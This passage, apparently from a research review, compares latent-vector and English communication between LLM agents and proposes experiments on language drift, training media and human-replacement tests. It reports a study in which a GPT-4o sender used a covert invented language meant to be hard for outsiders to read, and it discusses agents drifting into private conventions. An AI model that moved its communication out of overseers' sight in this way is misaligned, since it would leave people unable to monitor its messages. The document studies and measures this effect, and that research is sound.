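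Copies disagreed less, with 0.60 times the odds of a conflict compared with other pairs. Speaking order also mattered. When OpenAI's o3 opened the conversation with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77, where 1 is a complete solution, but they scored 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini opened. A fair test has to let each agent go first equally often.

One recent method makes the two rows of the table harder to separate. In *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (2026), the sender sends references to words, and each receiver converts them into its own internal vectors. No model needs extra training, and all 25 cross-model pairs in one test recovered the facts. The receiver ends up with vectors, but the exchange works only because the models share a vocabulary.

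### Changing only the medium in training

The most informative test would start with identical teams and train each in a different medium. One team would write English, with a penalty for moving away from ordinary usage. Another would write text of any kind, and a third would exchange vectors. All would get the same jobs, information, reward and computing budget. The team with unrestricted text separates the limits of ordinary English from the limits of tokens. If it does as well as the vector team, any shortfall in the English team comes from the restriction to ordinary English rather than from the use of text.

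Liu's survey calls for part of this, a text baseline with the same number of model calls and the same access to information. Matching computation takes more care, because a written message usually requires many more runs of the model than a latent one. In *J-Comm* (2026), the sender takes *T* wordless steps and the software passes on only *M* of them, so researchers can vary the sender's computation without changing the length of the message. They could do the same with a text agent by letting it reason privately before writing.

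HyLaT comes closest to the full test, though its teams differed in training method as well as medium. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) changed only the channel, without any training. Its agents bargained over supply contracts, first with words and then with only numerical offers and accept-or-reject decisions. Without words, they still reached agreement 96.4% of the time. Language reduced the buyer's advantage with some OpenAI models and increased it with some of Google's, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

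Suitable training methods for text teams already exist:

- *Optima* (2024) rewards agents for success, for using few tokens and for staying readable, which suits the English team.
- *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) gives credit to the individual statements and questions in a message, which would make text a stronger competitor.
- *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent on one collective reward, with no separate credit for each agent. Researchers could apply the same reward to all three teams.

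*Avalon-M1* also notes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's training adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay, which could push agents to shorten their messages.

Older experiments show how such training can change text. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) used two translation programs first trained on human language. One translated a sentence into an intermediate language, and the other translated that text into the target language. When the first program was rewarded only for the quality of the final translation, the intermediate language drifted dramatically. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) distinguishes structural drift, in which the form of the language changes, semantic drift, in which words change meaning, and pragmatic drift, in which the two agents adapt to each other until a person would interpret their messages differently than they do.

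Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study drift in models that reason alone and earn rewards for correct answers. They define it as

`LD(π) = E_x[ KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]`

where *P* describes the reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt *x*, *π* describes what the model writes, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *E_x* is an average over prompts. They prove that learning from fixed examples keeps drift below some finite limit, while rewarding only the answer sets no limit, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning text. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

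The last result does not prove that readable agents must perform worse. People's distribution always leaves some probability on wrong answers, so by this definition a model that reasoned in perfect English and never made a mistake would have infinite drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, though they argue that on problems people find hard, the meaning of the reasoning must change too. They have better evidence for a trade-off in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning became more readable but less accurate when its developers penalised mixing languages.

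Their experiments are more useful for designing the test. On tasks the starting model could not already do, training by reward caused more drift than training by example, so easy tasks might show no difference between the English team and the unrestricted one. Separate runs from the same model and data also drifted in different ways, so researchers would need several runs per medium. They could also pair agents from different runs to see whether the agents still understand each other.

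This test could also check Zhou and colleagues' claim that errors build up as agents keep talking in natural language. If they do, the vector team's lead should grow with the number of handoffs per job. A lead that stayed the same from the first handoff to the twentieth would suggest that using text carries a fixed disadvantage rather than causing errors to build up.

The equal start favors the English team, because its model has already learned from human writing and the vector team has nothing comparable to draw on. Someone who favors English could reply that this advantage is what makes English native. Plotting each team's success against the amount of training would separate the two senses of the word. If vectors start behind and later overtake English, English is native in the sense that models learned from it, and vectors are native in the sense that they work best. Training may also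 change the models themselves, so by the end the teams may differ in more than their channel. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes communication games in which partners' internal representations grew more alike.

### Putting a person in an agent's place

In the last test, the planner and the coder work for a long time without human readers. Then a skilled programmer secretly replaces the coder, with the same files, tools and messages. In a parallel run, the replacement is a new agent that has not seen the earlier conversation. If both replacements struggle, the team has developed private conventions. If only the person struggles, the messages suit models better than people.

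*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* includes a small version of such a test. A GPT-4o sender described one of ten invented flags, and 15 people and several models tried to pick it out. In the efficient and covert conditions, the sender used a language it had made up, and none of the receivers had its dictionary. The covert language was meant to be hard for outsiders to read.

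| Sender's language | People | GPT-4o receiver | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 85% | 97% | 80% |
| Efficient | 43% | 71% | 47% |
| Covert | 31% | 53% | 33% |

People did about as well as the average model in every condition, so the invented languages suited copies of the sender, not models in general. The comparison with English is uneven because the efficient messages had one word and the others had up to five. In a related test with the covert language, a Qwen receiver improved from 43% to 94% when it got the sender's dictionary instead of inventing its own. A dictionary might also have helped the people, but they weren't given one, so we don't know whether the medium itself was foreign to them or they just didn't know the vocabulary.

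How agents are trained also affects whether people can understand them. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) found pragmatic drift when a speaker learned together with its listener. Speakers trained with a fixed listener were then tested with people. The speaker that people understood best succeeded 88% of the time with the fixed listener and 87% with people. For another speaker, the figures were 80% and 68%.

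A programmer who replaces the coder may fail for ordinary reasons, such as being slower or less skilled, so the researchers also need to test the same programmer with plain English messages. The programmer may also fail because of missing context. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) studies English replies that people can't act on, and its remedies include defining any name the user has not seen. The programmer would therefore need access to everything the coder had seen. The researchers shouldn't tell the planner about the replacement, because it might start writing more clearly.

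### The survey's conditions as predictions

Liu expects latent messages to outperform natural language under four conditions. Researchers could test these conditions by starting with a team of agents that meets all four, then removing one condition at a time.

| Condition | How to remove it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agents are closely coupled | Send the planner's work through several other agents first | The advantage shrinks |
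| The user does not need to see the message | Require a readable record of each handoff | Writing the record uses up some of the savings |
| The models share a latent space, or researchers can align their spaces | Use an unfamiliar receiver with no converter | The advantage disappears |
| Delay is a binding constraint | Extend the deadline from seconds to an hour | The faster medium no longer gains from its speed |

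It would count against Liu's account if latent messages did worse than natural language with all four conditions in place. If they did better with one condition missing, that condition would not be necessary. For the third condition, Liu asks for tests on unseen pairs of models, so that a converter can't succeed by memorizing the pairs it trained on. The second condition differs from the others because it concerns what the owner needs rather than how well the agents understand each other.

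The causal audits described earlier suggest a fifth condition, that the sender has information the receiver lacks. Researchers could test this by comparing a version in which both agents get the bug report with one in which only the planner does.

If latent messages no longer outperformed text when the deadline was an hour, their benefit would be speed. That would be a good reason to use them, but it wouldn't suggest that English leaves out anything the coder needs. Zhou and colleagues' claim would have much stronger support if latent messages still did better with a loose deadline, equal training, and no limit on the length of the planner's text message.
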